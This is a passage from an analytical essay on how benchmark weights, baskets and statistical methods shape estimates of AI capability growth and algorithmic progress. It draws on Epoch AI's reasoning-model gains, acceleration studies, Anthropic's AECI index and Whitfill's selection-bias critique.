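Here x̄ is the average log multiplier, the result under equal weights. The covariance measures whether skills with more weight also gained more. The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The weights add up to 1, so their average is 1/n, and n times the covariance is the sum of (w<sub>i</sub> − 1/n)(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄), which simplifies to the weighted mean of x minus x̄.

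The next table uses logarithms to base 2, so the three multipliers become 4, 2 and 0 doublings, with an average of 2.

| Weight on coding | Weight on mathematics | Weight on recall | n × covariance (doublings) | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.0 |

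The last two rows shift a lot of weight without changing the result because they take equal amounts from, or give equal amounts to, the skills that gained most and least. Weights change the result only when they favour skills whose gains differ from the average. If the multipliers were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2, the second and third rows would give 2.99 and 3.08, so the choice of weights would matter little.

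Forecasts magnify the difference because growth compounds. A rate of 6.1 times a year becomes a factor of about 220 over three years, while 2.6 times a year becomes about 18.

### The gain from reasoning training

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models over the ordinary models they were probably built on. To find the training compute at which an ordinary model would match a reasoning model's score, it fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.

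On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across three math and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Estimates for the same pair of models also varied by benchmark. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget was 4 times as high on Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed little improvement on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction.

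These figures are enough for a rough test of different weights. Epoch AI had no Mock AIME score for o1 at its high setting, so the next table uses Claude's ratio to get an assumed gain of 4 × 9 = 36. It also uses an assumed gain of 1 for both writing and locating photographs.

| Whose work | Competition mathematics (36) | Science questions (9) | Fiction (1) | Locating photographs (1) | Combined gain |
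|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.2 |
| Mostly mathematics and science | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 13.5 |
| Mostly tasks that gained little | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 1.3 |

The same training method produces a combined gain ten times as large under the scientist's weights as under the novelist's. The difference is this large because gains on individual skills range from 1 to 36, and the scientist mostly needs the skills that improved most, while the novelist needs those that improved least.

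The choice of benchmarks can have the same effect as explicit weights. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. If the other 90% each had a tenfold gain, equal weights on every benchmark would give 10<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 8. Someone who split their time evenly between the two kinds of task would get 3.2. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks mostly have short answers that a program can check, which is where reasoning training helps most, so an equally weighted basket favours the tasks that gained. But ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, o1 beat GPT-4.5, which probably took more compute to train and had a reputation for good writing.

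The separate gains are also uncertain. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and to the extra thinking, so a test with a smaller token budget would have found a smaller gain. The fitted curve, however, biases the estimated gain downward. Larger models in a family usually have better methods as well as more compute, so the curve attributes too much of their improvement to compute and underestimates how much compute it would take to match the reasoning model's score.

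### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If only some skills speed up, a geometric index speeds up in proportion to their weight. Epoch AI's studies of whether AI progress accelerated in 2024 are an example.

Epoch AI's first study covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It took the 17 that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines fitted better than one in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The same method gave a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting six months later.

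Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them by how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a trend 2 to 3 times as steep for the reasoning models. On the fourth, a single straight line predicted best.

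| Measure | What it covers | Date of the acceleration | Size of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | April 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024) | 1.9 times (1.3 to 3.1); 2 to 3 times with separate lines |
| METR time horizon | Length of software tasks | October 2024 | 1.4 times; 2 to 3 times with separate lines |
| Combined mathematics index | Problems from school competitions to research level | Arrival of reasoning models, late 2024 | 2 to 3 times |
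| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | None found | None found |

The dates conflict with the usual explanation. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI and just outside the break's interval. The mismatch probably comes from fitting two lines that have to meet. Such a fit can't show a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the estimated break earlier. The later study allowed a jump and found one. Using scores into the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimates the pace at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

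WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for those conditions, but it also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

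Suppose checkable skills and other skills had been improving at the same pace, and then checkable skills sped up 2.5-fold while the others continued at the old pace. An index with 80% of its weight on checkable skills would show a 2.2-fold acceleration, and one with 20% would show 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's robustness checks remove individual models or blocks of time and change how the records are counted, but they keep the mix of skills in each measure fixed, so they don't test this effect.

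### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which it introduced in April 2026 in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses the same statistical method as the ECI and covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. However, it uses a different set of hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal and public benchmarks, so Anthropic cautions against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

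A rough comparison is still informative. The AECI column in the next table shows the figures Kaplan published in December, as listed by oaoage.

| Model | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 134 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | 138 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 140 |
| o1 | 143 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 147 | 149 |

Both indexes put the seven models in the same order. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points on the AECI and 18 on the other index, so the rate of progress over that period would be about a fifth higher on the AECI. Zhu's audit of his price index also found that a new basket hardly changed the ranking but changed the rate a great deal.

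To test whether Mythos Preview marked an acceleration, Anthropic fitted two lines to its own record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The second ratio depends on two models released two months apart, and extrapolating from such a short interval produces extreme rates, as it did for Scher's level 45.

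Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model. Easy benchmarks get almost no weight in a latent capability score, so a few hard ones largely determined the result.

Later models weaken the case for a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead at the old pace, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were back on the trend. In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, with intervals several points wide, and saw no further acceleration. Opus 5's score comes from 40 benchmarks and Mythos 5's from 67, so two models in the same index can be scored on different sets of benchmarks.

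Other analysts measured Mythos Preview's lead with their own sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, and found the model about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* put the lead at a few weeks at most on cybersecurity, a month or two on many high-quality benchmarks, and about three months on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test whose tasks the model may have partly memorised. The largest and smallest leads are both for cybersecurity. Analysts who agree on which skill to measure can therefore still get different results, because choosing the tests within a skill is also a choice of weights.

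### Why published rates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI collected published estimates of algorithmic progress. Most central estimates are between 3x and 20x per year, and the error bars on the pretraining estimates together run from 1.1x to 300x.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, predicting text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
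| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, overall judgment for catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Best guess of the post's author | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The interval for Ho and colleagues is much wider than in their original paper because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data. The central estimate stayed the same.

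Only part of this spread comes from weights and baskets. Each row of the next table changes mainly one thing.

| What changes | Comparison | Yearly rates |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Scher's levels, weighted equally or by his judgment | 30 and 57 |
| Basket | Rosetta Stone, dropping benchmarks at random | about 3 to 10 |
| Skill | Predicting text or classifying images | 2.8 and 2.5 |
| Period | ECI trend before and after April 2024 | about 2 and 12 |
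| Compute estimates | Scher's median, using only "confident" estimates or all of them | 13 and 70 |
| Statistical method | Rosetta Stone, main method or regression | 6 and 20 |

The basket and period rows are rough calculations that substitute different yearly capability gains into the earlier reconstruction of the Rosetta Stone estimate, keeping k at 0.168. The period row also involves converting ECI points to the paper's units, assuming that k and compute growth were the same before and after the break, and attributing the gains from reasoning training to algorithms.

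The image figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who studied more than a hundred computer vision models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every 9 months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. Hernandez and Brown's estimate on the same benchmark, ImageNet, was 1.7 times a year. So these two studies of one skill disagree more than two studies of different skills do.

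The table suggests that weights affect the rate less than the period, the compute estimates or the statistical method do. But dropping benchmarks at random moves the rate little because the covariance between weights and gains stays close to zero on average. In the reasoning example, the rate changed tenfold because the weights followed the gains. A user with unusual needs would probably see a change more like this one.

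The high estimates are also hard to reconcile with particular models. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at a gain of 10 times a year it should need about a millionth of the compute for the same capability. Epoch AI's author doubts that algorithms alone could account for this, since the two designs aren't very different, and thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. He also compared GPT-3 with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models that took about the same compute to train. Their scores on a single benchmark, MMLU, imply a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

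### Whitfill's critique

The estimate by Ho and colleagues has a source of error unrelated to skills or weights. It assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers differ, and that they decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If so, the regression mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of more data and compute.

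To show the effect, Whitfill simplifies the formula to one input, the number of training tokens D:

$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\ln D-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)-\beta\,\varepsilon,$$

where L is the loss, B is a constant, Y − Y<sub>0</sub> is the time since the start of the data, and ε is how much better than average a developer's methods are for that year. The yearly log rate of progress is β<sub>year</sub>/β. Nobody outside the developer observes ε, so the regression leaves it out.

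If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of good methods to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. This could happen because a company with strong data engineering is probably strong at algorithms too. But a developer whose methods already give it the leading model has less reason to pay for more data, which could make the estimated rate too high.

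Whitfill can't observe which of these is true but has one piece of evidence. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If their β is nine times too small, dividing by it would overstate the log rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two studies differ in other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. If the ninefold correction applied to their whole log rate, their estimate of 2.8 times a year would fall to about 1.1.

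Whitfill also simulated this bias using the actual dates and dataset sizes. With a true rate of 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ. No choice of test corpus or weights would fix it. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changes a developer's compute without affecting its methods.

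### Reporting a rate

A publisher can let readers judge how much the weights matter by giving each skill's multiplier and a range alongside the headline figure. With multipliers of 16, 4 and 1, the equally weighted figure is 4. If each skill must have at least 10% of the weight, the figure can range from 1.5 to 10.6. Without a minimum, one skill could have all the weight, and the range would be an uninformative 1 to 16.

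Leave-one-out results show how much the figure depends on each skill. It falls to 2 without coding, stays at 4 without mathematics, and rises to 8 without recall. Closely related benchmarks have to be dropped together. In the earlier example with coding split into two benchmarks, dropping one would lower the figure from 5.7 to 4, while dropping both would lower it to 2.

Random deletion is a weaker test for the same reason. Anthropic calculates its error bars by refitting the AECI 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and reported that the ratio of slopes was relatively stable, but the system card doesn't give the ratio for each removal, which an outsider would need. The test should also track the published rate, since a ranking can stay the same while the rate halves.

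Publishing the weights is harder for a latent capability score, because the weights differ between models. Epoch AI lists the 59 benchmarks in the ECI and generates the list from the same configuration file the calculation uses, so the list always matches the calculation. Readers still can't see how much each benchmark counted towards a given model's score. Epoch AI could calculate this from the fitted curves and publish it beside the score.

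*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic at first shared its AECI scores only as a chart, so the values had to be read off the image. Anthropic has good reason to keep internal test questions private, since other developers could train on them. It could still publish each benchmark's subject and its weight in each score, which would let readers check how much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from coding.
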